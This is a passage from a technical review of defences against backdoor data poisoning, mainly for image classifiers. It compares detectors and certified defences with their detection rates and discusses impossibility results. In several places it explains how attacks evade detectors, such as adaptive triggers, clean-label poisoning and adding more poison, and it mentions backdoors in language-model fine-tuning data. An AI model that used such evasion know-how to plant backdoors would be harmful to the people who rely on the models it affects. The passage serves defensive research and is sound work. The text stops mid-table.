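SCR's FPR is low overall but may be high within a single class, because SCR removes images only from classes it considers suspicious. An FPR of 0.4% on CIFAR-100 is about 200 clean images. If they all came from the target class, SCR discarded around 40% of the clean images in that class. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 gives about 20%. After retraining, accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points lower than after perfect removal of the poison. This difference may be due to chance, since networks trained on the original clean data did no better on two of the three datasets.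 Overall accuracy was within 0.3 points of that after perfect removal, and the average ASR was at most 0.5%. SCR removed nothing from datasets without poison.

SCR's accuracy depends on a reference set of thirty labelled images per class, which means 300 for CIFAR-10 but 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet. Detection became worse with very few images. SCR also assumes a single target class. If an all-to-all attack shifted the residuals of every class, none would be far above the median, so SCR would not select any class for inspection. Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work. For these attacks, FLARE and AGPD provide better evidence, with good results at high poisoning rates.

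## What can be gained by changing or watching the training itself?

With almost every detector described so far, the defender first trains a model in the ordinary way, just as the attacker expects, and only then looks for differences between poisoned and clean examples. Qi and colleagues call this the *post-hoc workflow* and argue that defenders who use it give up their main advantage, which is control over the training.

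With ordinary training, the attack and the dataset determine how far apart poisoned and clean activations lie, and a better detector cannot always make up for a small gap. SPECTRE caught at least 77.8% of the poisoned samples in each of the eleven attacks that Qi and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, but it caught none in four of their nine attacks on GTSRB.

### Confusion training

Their alternative, confusion training, uses trusted images with wrong labels to make a network lose its ability to classify ordinary images while keeping the backdoor.

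1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset in the ordinary way.
2. Draw one random batch from the untrusted dataset and one from the trusted images.
3. Give each trusted image a random wrong label.
4. Update the network on the combined loss $\big(\ell_{\text{data}} + (\lambda-1)\,\ell_{\text{wrong}}\big)/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 20$, the wrong labels count 19 times as much as the untrusted data.
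5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 6,000 batches.
6. Keep the untrusted examples with the lowest loss and start again from step 1 with these. Over five repetitions, the share kept falls from a half to a fifth, then to 4%, 2% and 1% of the dataset.
7. After the last round, flag every example whose label the network still predicts, but only in classes that look like targets.

The wrong labels contradict everything the network has learned about birds and lorries, but not the backdoor, because no trusted image carries the trigger. The method must draw new wrong labels for every batch. If the labels stayed the same, the network could memorise them together with the whole untrusted dataset, and step 7 would then flag everything. The method also never draws the correct label. A network guessing at random would match the labels of 10% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and training it to avoid the correct answer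 pushes the false positive rate below that.

Step 6 makes the backdoor easier to learn in each round. Suppose 150 of 50,000 images (0.3%) are poisoned. If the selection keeps all of them, they make up 30% of the 500 images in the last round. To find the target classes, the method splits each class into the examples the network still fits and those it does not, and tests whether two groups describe the activations much better than one. SCAn uses a similar test.

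Confusion training took 150 minutes for CIFAR-10 on one graphics card, about twice as long as spectral signatures. It was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG-16 and DenseNet-121, which Qi and colleagues consider harder to train.

### How much poison it catches

Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 14 types of attack and compared it with 14 other defences. They used four datasets: CIFAR-10, GTSRB, ImageNet and Ember, a collection of Windows program files for training malware detectors. For each attack on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, they tried to find the lowest poisoning rate at which the attack still worked well. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, this was 0.3% of the dataset.

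Confusion training caught at least 96.0% of the poison in every attack on CIFAR-10 and at least 94.2% on GTSRB, with a false positive rate of at most 3.5%. After retraining, the attack success rate was never above 3.7%. On Ember, the method caught at least 99.8% of the poison with a false positive rate of 3%, and two backdoors that had worked 84% and 62% of the time stopped working altogether.

The difference from the older detectors was largest for TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, three attacks that add triggered images with correct labels. Adap-Blend is like Adap-Patch, but its trigger is a faint pattern across the picture. The table gives the TPR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

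| Detector | TaCT | Adap-Patch | Adap-Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training | 100% / 98.5% | 96.0% / 94.2% | 96.2% / 98.3% |
| SPECTRE | 100% / 0% | 77.8% / 0% | 90.2% / 0% |
| Spectral signatures | 25.3% / 98.7% | 1.1% / 64.7% | 51.6% / 43.4% |
| Activation clustering | 0% / 99.5% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| SCAn | 0% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the backdoor after it has lost the ordinary features. An attacker can try to break this assumption by making the backdoor depend on those features, as in an all-to-all attack. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned like this, the TPR fell to 86.6%, though the ASR after retraining was only 5.7%. Hou and colleagues found the far worse results mentioned above when 10% was poisoned. Qi and colleagues also tried rotation as a trigger, which adds no artificial pattern to the image. The TPR was 83.6%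 and the ASR after retraining was 7.2%.

The trusted images are the other weak point. Qi and colleagues took theirs from the test sets, so the images closely resembled the clean training images. With less similar images, the wrong labels might leave some of the ordinary features intact. Pu and colleagues do not need trusted images. They use adversarial perturbations to pick out examples that are probably clean, make the network unlearn them, and train it further on the rest, so that it retains mainly the backdoor.

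### Anti-backdoor learning

A defence can also avoid the need for trusted data by using the order in which a network learns. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine attacks and recorded the average loss during training. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on poisoned examples than on clean ones, and in six the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs. This makes sense because a fixed trigger is a simpler cue to the label than the varied appearance of birds. The loss on poisoned examples also tended to fall faster for stronger attacks.

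The defender still can't just delete the examples with the lowest loss after a few epochs. Some poisoned examples have a high loss even when the average is low, and some attacks need only 50 or 100 examples. If the defender waits longer, many clean examples reach a low loss too. Anti-backdoor learning therefore widens the gap during the first 20 of 100 epochs by replacing the ordinary loss $\ell$ with

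$$\operatorname{sign}(\ell-\gamma)\cdot\ell,\qquad \gamma=0.5.$$

Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but below that the gradient changes sign and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means the network gives the example's label a probability of $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. The loss on clean examples tends to stay near this level, while the loss on poisoned ones falls so quickly that many drop well below it.

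After epoch 20, the method isolates the 1% of examples with the lowest loss. For the remaining 80 epochs, it lowers the loss on all other examples and raises it on the isolated ones. It does not need to find every poisoned example, because they share a trigger and a target class, and unlearning the connection between the two on a few examples weakens it for all of them.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method reduced the average ASR from 97.7% to 7.7%. Clean accuracy averaged 84.8%, about a percentage point higher than in the undefended models but below the 89.1% of a network trained on clean data. With half of the dataset poisoned, the method reduced the ASR of four attacks from 100% to between 5% and 27%, but at a poisoning rate of 70%, two of them still worked more than 60% of the time. In one comparison, Li and colleagues isolated 20% of the data and retrained from scratch on the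 rest, which left an ASR of 11.2%, compared with 3.0% for unlearning.

At low poisoning rates the method did much worse. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the ASR stayed at 95% or more for five of eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, including TaCT, Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend. These three attacks include triggered images with correct labels, which make the backdoor rule more complicated, so the network probably learns it later. The isolation rate is also hard to choose. If 150 images are poisoned, isolating 1% of CIFAR-10 means unlearning at least 350 clean images. Qi and colleagues therefore reduced the rate to 0.1% on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on GTSRB. The method also unlearns some images when none are poisoned, and on clean GTSRB data it lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 84.0%.

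Anti-backdoor learning needs no extra training run, because the single run produces the final model. It gives the defender a repaired model but not a cleaned dataset, since the 1% of the data it isolates may contain only a small part of the poison.

### Telltale: the loss after the network has converged

Poisoned examples do not always have the lower loss that anti-backdoor learning assumes. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, NDSS security symposium, 2025) plots the loss for two attacks that contradict this assumption. With a partial backdoor, which works only on images from one source class, as in TaCT, the poisoned examples often had a higher loss than the clean ones. With Narcissus, a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger that needs just 0.05% of CIFAR-10, or 25 images, the loss on the poisoned images was higher throughout.

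The detector Telltale uses the whole sequence of losses for each example and looks for a group whose sequences differ from the rest. It therefore doesn't need to assume whether poisoned or clean examples have the lower loss.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and record the loss of every example after each epoch.
2. Discard the epochs before the validation loss levels off.
3. Shorten the remaining sequences with an autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it.
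4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes a sequence as a sum of waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
5. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, which joins points that have enough close neighbours and leaves the others out as outliers.

DBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters in advance. A clean dataset should form a single cluster, in which case the defender removes little or nothing. When Gao and colleagues used 2-means instead, it flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

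The paper claims a detection accuracy (its term for the TPR) of at least 95.52% and an FPR of at most 0.61% in all its experiments, but in its own results the TPR was 94.65% on a set of spoken digits and the FPR reached 1.97% for Adap-Blend. These are still good results for a method without trusted data. The following comparison on CIFAR-10 includes ASSET, which lowers the loss on trusted images while raising it on the untrusted dataset, so that mainly poisoned examples end up with a high loss. Each cell gives the TPR and FPR.

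| Attack | Telltale | Confusion training | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 95.5% / 0.6% | 12.0% / 8.3% | 90.7% / 1.5% |
| Partial backdoor | 97.6% / 0.5% | 96.8% / 2.4% | 73.4% / 37.5% |
| Adap-Blend | 95.3% / 2.0% | 93.5% / 4.9% | 65.3% / 24.6% |
| None | – / 1.2% | – / 6.6% | – / 37.0% |

Confusion training caught only three of the 25 Narcissus images. The trigger in this attack resembles ordinary features of the target class, so a network that has unlearned those features may no longer fit the poisoned images. On clean data, the method's false positive rate was 6.6%, three times the 2.2% that Qi and colleagues measured on the same dataset. Gao and colleagues wrongly state that Qi and colleagues did not test clean data.

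Telltale uses each example's loss, so it also works on tasks without classes, where clustering activations within each label would make little sense. Gao and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from 4,113 photographs, after adding a white square to 1% of them and changing their age labels to 50. Telltale found all the altered photographs and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the clean ones.

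It is less clear why the method works. The Fourier transform evidently matters, since without it the TPR on CIFAR-10 fell to 83.3% and the FPR rose to 40.1%. But Telltale applies the transform to the autoencoder's output, whose numbers do not correspond to successive epochs, so the frequencies do not simply measure how fast the loss fluctuates. Discarding the early epochs also helped, raising the TPR from 90.2% to 99.9% for a patch trigger.

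Telltale assumes that poisoned and clean losses still behave differently after convergence. No attack in the paper was designed to break this assumption in the way that Adap-Blend was designed to hide in the activations. An attacker could try to select poisoned examples whose losses fluctuate like those of clean ones. The paper also reports no retrained models. Telltale missed 67 of WaNet's poisoned images, and the paper notes that the network did not assign 40 of these to the target class anyway. Those 40 could still be harmful, because a different final model might learn from them.

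Telltale requires one ordinary training run plus the training of a small autoencoder. The ordinary run may have to be long. Gao and colleagues trained for 120 epochs in most of the CIFAR-10 tests but for 400 against Narcissus.

### Incompatibility clustering

The loss of a single example is a noisy signal. In *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks*, Jin, Sun and Rinard (2021) instead test whether training on one group of examples improves performance on another. Training on ordinary birds doesn't help a network classify aeroplanes with a trigger as birds, nor does training on those aeroplanes help it classify ordinary birds.

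Let $\epsilon(S\mid T)$ be the average error on the set $S$ after training on a random part, such as a quarter, of $S$ and another set $T$ together, written $\epsilon(S)$ when $T$ is empty. $T$ is *incompatible* with $S$ if adding it does not reduce this error, that is, if $\epsilon(S)\le\epsilon(S\mid T)$.

Now suppose that clean and poisoned data are incompatible, and so are all their subsets. Among all subsets of the training set, take those with the lowest error $\epsilon^*$, and let $S^*$ be the smallest of these. Could $S^*$ contain both a clean part $U$ and a poisoned part $V$? Its error is the average over the two parts, weighted by size, which gives

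$$|S^*|\,\epsilon^* = |U|\,\epsilon(U\mid V)+|V|\,\epsilon(V\mid U)\;\ge\;|U|\,\epsilon(U)+|V|\,\epsilon(V).$$

At least one of $\epsilon(U)$ and $\epsilon(V)$ must then be no greater than $\epsilon^*$. That part would do at least as well as $S^*$ with fewer examples, which contradicts the choice of $S^*$, so the subset that best predicts itself is entirely clean or entirely poisoned. A defender could remove it, repeat the search on the rest, and eventually split the whole dataset into unmixed groups.

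Nobody can train a network on every possible subset, so Jin and colleagues use an approximation called *inverse self-paced learning*. The method trains a network on a random quarter of the current subset for a few epochs, computes the loss of every example, keeps those with the lowest loss and repeats with a smaller subset. On CIFAR-10, each run of the method ends with about an eighth of the dataset, and eight runs divide up all of it.

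The defender does not yet know which groups are clean. Repeating the procedure three times yields 24 groups. A network trained on each group then votes on the class of every example. An example stays in the dataset if the most common vote matches its label, or if its loss is in the lower half of the losses for its class. The vote relies on clean data being in the majority. A final training run recovers some of the clean examples that the vote excluded.

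The defence succeeded in 134 of 165 scenarios on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Success meant that the trigger switched fewer than 1% of the test images from the correct class to the one the attacker wanted. Against small patches that turn one CIFAR-10 class into another, the defence succeeded in 22 of 24 cases, while the best of three older methods succeeded in five. Jin and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the procedure and chose which images to poison accordingly, and the defence succeeded in 20 of 24 cases. The defence removed roughly 3,800 clean CIFAR-10 images, and accuracy fell from 93% to about 91%.

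The defence became less reliable as the amount of poison increased, succeeding in 50 of 55 scenarios with 5% of the source class poisoned, 48 with 10% and 36 with 20%. In one case with 1,000 images of birds labelled as dogs, the defence left 981 in the dataset and the backdoor worked 74% of the time. Perhaps there were so many similar images that they ended up in several groups and influenced the vote. The assumption that clean and poisoned data are incompatible is also weaker for clean-label attacks. When Jin and colleagues added clean-label poison to CIFAR-10, overall accuracy on clean images fell, but accuracy on the target class rose because the altered images still showed that class. The defence still succeeded in 41 of 45 such scenarios.

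This method takes the most compute in this group. The 24 voting networks each train for 40 epochs on an eighth of the data, for a total equal to 120 epochs on the full dataset. The recovery step adds at most another 100, and the searches add more. Cleaning CIFAR-10 therefore takes as much compute as two to three ordinary training runs, before the defender trains the final model.

### Meta-Sift: finding clean examples instead

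A defender who only needs a reference set can look for a few hundred examples that are certainly clean, rather than finding all the poison. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) first measured how clean such a set must be. A detector that looks for traces of triggers in an image's frequencies caught 99.95% of the poison with 100 clean reference images, but only 3.1% when one of the 100 was poisoned. In another test, eight poisoned images among 1,000 made a backdoor removal method fail, raising the attack success rate from 12.6% to 81.8%.

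Manual inspection does not reliably produce a set that clean. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 people from three data-labelling companies and gave them CIFAR-10 datasets of 1,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. The inspectors missed about 8% of the poisoned images when only the labels were wrong, 11% when the images were also altered, and more than 86% when the labels were correct. Flagging a tenth of the images at random would miss 90%. The inspectors also flagged 9% of the clean images.

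Existing scores were not good enough for selecting clean examples either, even though the defender is free to choose only those that look safest. Selection by early loss, the signal used by anti-backdoor learning, did worse than random selection in two of four attacks. For the Narcissus attack, 90% of examples chosen at random from the target class were clean, compared with 82% of those chosen by early loss.

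Meta-Sift searches for a split of the dataset such that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. For a chosen part $B$ of the dataset $D$, let $\theta(B)$ be the parameters after training on $B$. The method looks for

$$\max_{B}\sum_{z\in D\setminus B}L\big(\theta(B),z\big),\qquad |B|\ge\tfrac{1}{2}|D|,$$

where $L(\theta(B),z)$ is the loss on example $z$. A model trained on clean images will do badly on aeroplanes labelled as birds. If it has already seen such images in training, it will do better on the others, so the worst split should put all the poison on the same side. The condition on size makes the larger side the clean one.

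As with incompatibility clustering, trying every split of the data is impossible. Zeng and colleagues give each example a weight between 0 and 1, and train a small second network alongside the classifier to compute that weight from the example's loss. The classifier trains on the weighted examples, then the second network adjusts the weights so that low-weight examples have a high loss, and the two steps repeat. The defender trains several such pairs of networks from different random starting points and uses each pair to weight slightly altered copies of every image. The defender then averages the weights for each image and takes the images with the highest averages from every class.

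Zeng and colleagues report that the method produced reference sets with no poisoned examples against a wide range of attacks. It takes much less computation than a full training run because each pair of networks trains only briefly. Qi and colleagues suggest using it to get trusted images for confusion training.

The method assumes that poisoned examples are a minority and differ from clean ones. It can fail if poisoned images outnumber the clean images of the target class, as in the Tiny ImageNet example above, because the poisoned images could then look normal for that class. The method will also tend to leave out rare but valid images, because they are hard to predict from the rest. A detector calibrated on the selected images might then flag more clean but unusual examples than expected.

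### PSBD: switching off parts of a trained network

*PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) detects poison by disturbing a network after it has learned the backdoor. It uses *dropout*, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Developers normally use dropout during training to stop a network from relying too much on single neurons. PSBD instead trains without dropout and switches it on when the network classifies the training examples.

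They first measured how much the network's confidence varied over several passes with dropout. This worked for the BadNets attack, where confidence varied less for poisoned images than for clean ones, but not for WaNet. They then checked whether the predicted class changed. For both attacks, at a suitable dropout rate, about 80% of the predictions for clean CIFAR-10 images changed, but almost none of those for poisoned images did. Nearly all the changed predictions moved to the target class.

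They explain this by a *neuron bias*. In a network with a backdoor, many neurons favour the target class. An intact network has enough information to outweigh this bias for an ordinary image of a bird or lorry. When much of that information is lost, the bias determines the prediction. The trigger is a simpler and more robust signal, so the prediction for a poisoned image stays the same. Networks without a backdoor also show the effect, but for a different class. In one clean network, about 60% of the changed predictions moved to a single class.

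PSBD scores each training example by how much the predicted probabilities change when dropout is switched on, and flags those with low scores. The defender sets the threshold using clean images, which don't need labels. Li and colleagues used 2,500 images from the CIFAR-10 test set in their first experiments. The method needs one ordinary training run and a few more passes through the data (three in these experiments), but no second model.

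The method depends on the trigger being more robust than ordinary features, which may not hold for attacks that split the trigger into parts or make it depend on the content of the picture. If dropout pushes most predictions towards the target class, clean images in that class may also look as stable as poisoned ones, because they are already predicted as that class. This could partly explain why, in the comparison by Yang and colleagues, PSBD had a much higher FPR on CIFAR-10, where each class holds a tenth of the images, than on CIFAR-100.

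## Can poisoned examples be recognised without assumptions about the attack?

Every detector described so far relies on a particular trace, such as a shift in the activations or a loss that falls unusually early, and can miss attacks that don't leave it. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no detector can work without some assumption about the data or the attack. In their view, a trigger is just another feature of the data, and without such an assumption it can't be distinguished from features that occur naturally.

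### Hats and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues generated pictures of hats, pasted them onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and kept the label "cat". A network trained on the altered dataset was more likely to classify other objects as cats when they had a hat on. The altered photographs look fairly realistic and their labels are correct. A dataset that nobody had tampered with could contain similar images if enough people photographed their cats in hats.

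In their other example, ordinary image features work like triggers even though nobody has poisoned the data. ImageNet has a class called "tennis ball", and adding a small tennis ball to a photograph of something else can make an ordinary network classify the photograph as "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, adding antlers to pictures of other things makes a "deer" classification more likely.

Natural triggers of this kind are common. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, examined 56 models from the internet and found 315 such triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet network assign 94% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In a model that rates film reviews, inserting the word "tomatoes" changed the rating of 90% of the test reviews.

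An attacker can also use objects that already appear in the photographs as triggers. Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, searched ImageNet and Open Images, another large collection, for objects that often appear alongside others. If an attacker relabels photographs of tables with a pencil on them as "chair", the pencil becomes a trigger without the attacker editing any images.

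### Does the conclusion follow?

If an attacker and an honest photographer could deliver exactly the same dataset, a detector that receives only the dataset could not tell the two cases apart. It would flag the same images in both. Training a network on the data and reading its activations doesn't help, because this adds no information about where the data came from.

But it only rules out a detector that works for every attack on every dataset. Honest annotators are unlikely to label hundreds of stickered stop signs as speed limit signs, and a defender can reasonably rely on that. Khaddaj and colleagues would point out that this is an assumption about the data, but it is a fairly safe one. The practical issue is therefore which assumptions an attacker can easily break.

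The tennis ball is weaker evidence than the hats, because the photograph does contain a tennis ball and so the network's answer isn't plainly wrong. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* requires a trigger to leave the true label unchanged, which arguably excludes this case. The small patches of Tao and colleagues meet that condition, but they were found by searching trained networks and need not correspond to any group of training images that a filter could remove. They show that clean data can produce a vulnerable model, which is a separate problem from recognising poison.

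*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) also gives a formal version of the argument. It considers a detector that is given the exact distribution of clean data, which no real defender has. The detector must tell clean training sets from poisoned ones for every attack whose examples are distributed differently enough from clean data. If the number of possible inputs is infinite, there is always an attack that it can detect no better than chance. If the number is finite, the minimum training set size the detector needs grows roughly with its square root. For CIFAR-10 and an error rate of 10%, that is at least $10^{3697}$ images.

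A simple case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean images are spread evenly over all possible images, and the attacker draws only from a secret, random thousandth of them. The two distributions are very different, but each poisoned image looks ordinary on its own. The detector can find the attack only if images repeat more often than they would in clean data, and with so many possible images, repeats are very rare.

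We can infer little about practical backdoors from this worst case. The theorem requires poisoned and clean examples to differ in distribution, but it doesn't require a network to learn anything from the poison. A useful backdoor has to work on new inputs, so the poisoned examples must share some regularity that a network can learn, and a detector may be able to find it too. Pichler and colleagues also stress that detection can work in specific scenarios.

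One modest restriction on the attacker can make detection possible in principle. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker alters a model directly and the defender must decide whether a given input is the trigger. If the attacker could choose everything, they could swap the original and backdoored models, and the defender would be unable to tell which was which. The trigger is therefore drawn at random after the attacker has fixed the original model and before they build the backdoored one, so they cannot choose a pattern to which the model already responds, such as the tennis ball.

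Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of inputs on which the two models may disagree. With unlimited computing power, the defender's chance of success approaches 1 exactly when $\varepsilon$ becomes small compared with $1/\mathrm{VC}$. Here VC is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible the class of models is. But under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient detector exists for polynomial-size circuits, a very broad class of models.

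### Four kinds of assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples form distinct groups in the model's activations. Attackers who know this can design poisoned examples whose activations overlap with those of clean ones, so not all backdoor attacks produce this separation.

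Other defences assume something about the trigger itself, such as that it is small, which can give a guarantee in simple settings. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* considers linear classifiers on data whose classes are separated by a margin $\gamma$, with a trigger that moves an input by at most $\gamma$. With enough poisoned examples, no linear classifier can fit the whole training set while keeping that margin, so the failure to find one reveals the attack. But an attacker can also use a large trigger, such as a hat, which people overlook because it looks like a normal part of the picture.

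A defender can also make assumptions about how poison affects the model's behaviour. Jin and colleagues' inverse self-paced learning assumes that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones. This assumption is less certain for clean-label attacks.

The last kind of assumption is about the clean data. If every feature that matters for accuracy occurs in more examples than the attacker can alter, a defender can train a model that ignores any rarer feature, malicious or not. Real datasets don't fit this assumption well, because many features that a network needs occur in only a few examples. Certified defences, discussed below, lose accuracy as a result.

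Newer detectors still depend on such assumptions. SCR, the detector of Yang and colleagues, needs a single target class and trusted images.

### The backdoor as the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, which they tie to the attack's success. They define a feature $\phi$ as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as "has cat ears" or "contains the trigger", and its *support* as the set of training examples that have it.

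To measure strength, they train networks on random subsets of the data. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the average margin on examples with the feature when the subset contains exactly $k$ others like them. The margin is the network's raw score for the example's given label minus its highest score for any other class. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

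A rare dog breed is a strong feature because adding one photograph of it to the training data makes a network considerably better at recognising that breed, whereas adding one more picture with grass in it changes little.

If $p$ examples are poisoned and each subset contains a share $\alpha$ of the data, a subset contains about $\alpha p$ poisoned examples. The assumption is that at $k=\alpha p$ the backdoor is stronger than any other feature with a support of size $p$. The justification is that triggered inputs have a low margin for the target class when the training data contains no poisoned examples and a high margin when it contains all $p$, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere between 0 and $p$.

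Khaddaj and colleagues add that if another feature were stronger than the backdoor, it would make a better trigger, and there would be no reason for a defence to flag the backdoor first. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker only needs a trigger that works, even if a better one exists. A defender who removes the examples containing a strong natural feature also loses useful data and keeps the poison.

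### From datamodels to a submatrix

Computing the strength directly requires knowing which examples have the feature, and for the backdoor, that is what the defender wants to find out. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this requirement by using *datamodels*, which use the list of examples a network was trained on to predict how it will treat a given example. For each example $z$, a datamodel assigns a weight $w_{iz}$ to every training example $i$. The predicted margin on $z$ is the sum of the weights of the examples in the training subset. To fit the weights, the defender trains many networks on random subsets of the training data and runs a linear regression on the results.

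Now replace one example that lacks the feature with one that has it. On average, the predicted margin changes by the mean weight of the examples with the feature minus the mean weight of those without it. Averaging this over the support $\Phi$ gives an estimate of the strength, where $n$ is the size of the dataset:

$$s_\phi(\alpha p)\approx\frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi}w_{iz}-\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}w_{iz}\right).$$

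An invented dataset of four examples, with A and B poisoned, shows how this helps. Each entry is the row example's weight for the column example.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The formula gives 3 − 0 = 3 for the pair A and B, 1 for C and D, and 0 for a mixed pair such as A and C. The defender can therefore try every pair and keep the one with the highest value, without knowing what the trigger looks like. In general, the task is to choose the $p$ examples whose rows and columns cross at entries with the largest sum, after correcting for each column's total. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the best choice is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the backdoor is sufficiently stronger than every other feature and the datamodels are accurate enough.

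For CIFAR-10 the matrix has 2.5 billion entries, the number of poisoned images is unknown, and no fast exact method is known for the problem. The defence therefore tries ten group sizes from 10 to 5,120. For each size, it starts from 1,000 random selections and keeps swapping one image in and one out as long as this increases the sum. An image's score depends on how often it ends up in the final selections, with small selections counting for more. The defence then removes the highest-scoring 10% of the dataset and retrains the model.

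### Eight settings on CIFAR-10

They tested the method with ResNet-9, a small image network, against four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks. Two of the clean-label attacks used adversarial perturbations to make the images harder to recognise, and the other two, marked "plain" below, only added the trigger. The table gives the accuracy on test images with the trigger added. Unlike ASR, this should be high. A network unaffected by the trigger classifies about 86% of these images correctly, the same as for ordinary images. A network that always assigns images with the trigger to the target class still scores 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to that class.

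| Setting | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| 2. Dirty-label, 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| 3. Dirty-label, 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| 4. Dirty-label, 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 85.2% | 83.7% |
| 5. Clean-label, 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
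| 6. Clean-label, 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| 7. Clean-label, plain, 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| 8. Clean-label, plain, 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The paper defines the poisoning rate as a share of the whole training set, but its clean-label rates are probably shares of the target class. At 10% of the whole set, a clean-label attack would have to mark every image in that class.

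The datamodel method was the only one to stay above 83% in every setting, but inverse self-paced learning did better in six of the eight. Inverse self-paced learning fell behind only against the plain clean-label attacks, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 26.1% in the last setting compared with 3.4% for datamodels. This fits the weakness described above. The network still learns about birds from a plain picture of a bird with a trigger, whereas it probably learns less from a perturbed one, which would therefore remain incompatible with the clean data.

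Some of the attacks were weak. Without a defence, the attack success rate exceeded 60% only in settings 1, 2 and 4, and it was 15.7% in setting 5. The datamodel method lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points, more than inverse self-paced learning did in any setting. Such losses are likely when a method always removes 10% of the training images. In setting 1, at least 4,250 of the 5,000 removed images must have been clean.

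### 100,000 networks and a failed assumption

For each setting, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks in about a day on 16 graphics cards, which was feasible because each network took only about 40 seconds. *Delta-Influence* (2024) says that attribution methods that depend on retraining require a prohibitive amount of computation even for moderately large models, and that gradient-based methods, which require less, are often less reliable. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tested whether TRAK, one of the less demanding methods, could find backdoor examples in a language model's fine-tuning data, and it did no better than chance.

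The central assumption also failed at first in setting 2. Khaddaj and colleagues tested it with the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image gets a higher value than a random clean one. When they used the true set of poisoned images to compute the strengths, the AUROC was at least 97% in seven settings but only 60.9% in setting 2, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When each subset held half of the data, adding more poison no longer changed the margin on poisoned images. The networks had apparently learned the backdoor from fewer examples, so its measured strength was almost zero even though the attack succeeded 96% of the time.

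With subsets of 30% of the data, the AUROC rose to 99.3%. The researchers could see the problem because they knew which images were poisoned. A real defender would not know this, and would have to try several subset sizes, training a separate collection of networks for each, and decide which result to trust. The argument for the assumption guarantees a steep rise somewhere between no poison and all of it, but that may not be where the defender measures. An attacker might therefore evade detection by adding more poison.

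The approximate search also loses accuracy. Its scores had an AUROC between 74% and 96%, but removing the top-scoring images still brought the attack success rate below 4% in every setting.

### Certified defences

Certified defences limit how much a small number of examples can affect the result, so they don't need to recognise poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training set into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each and combines their predictions by vote. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content (for images, the sum of the pixel values), so an attacker cannot change where other examples are assigned. Inserting or deleting an example therefore changes at most one classifier and its vote.

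Suppose 35 of 50 classifiers vote "bird" and 10 vote "cat", the second most common answer. Twelve poisoned images could change at most 12 votes from "bird" to "cat", and "bird" would still win by 23 to 22. Therefore, no 12 insertions or deletions can change the answer for this input, whatever the trigger looks like. Altering an existing image counts as two changes, because it deletes one image and inserts another, possibly in a different part of the training data.

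The last column below gives the number of insertions or deletions for which at least half of the test images were both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Classifiers | Clean accuracy | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
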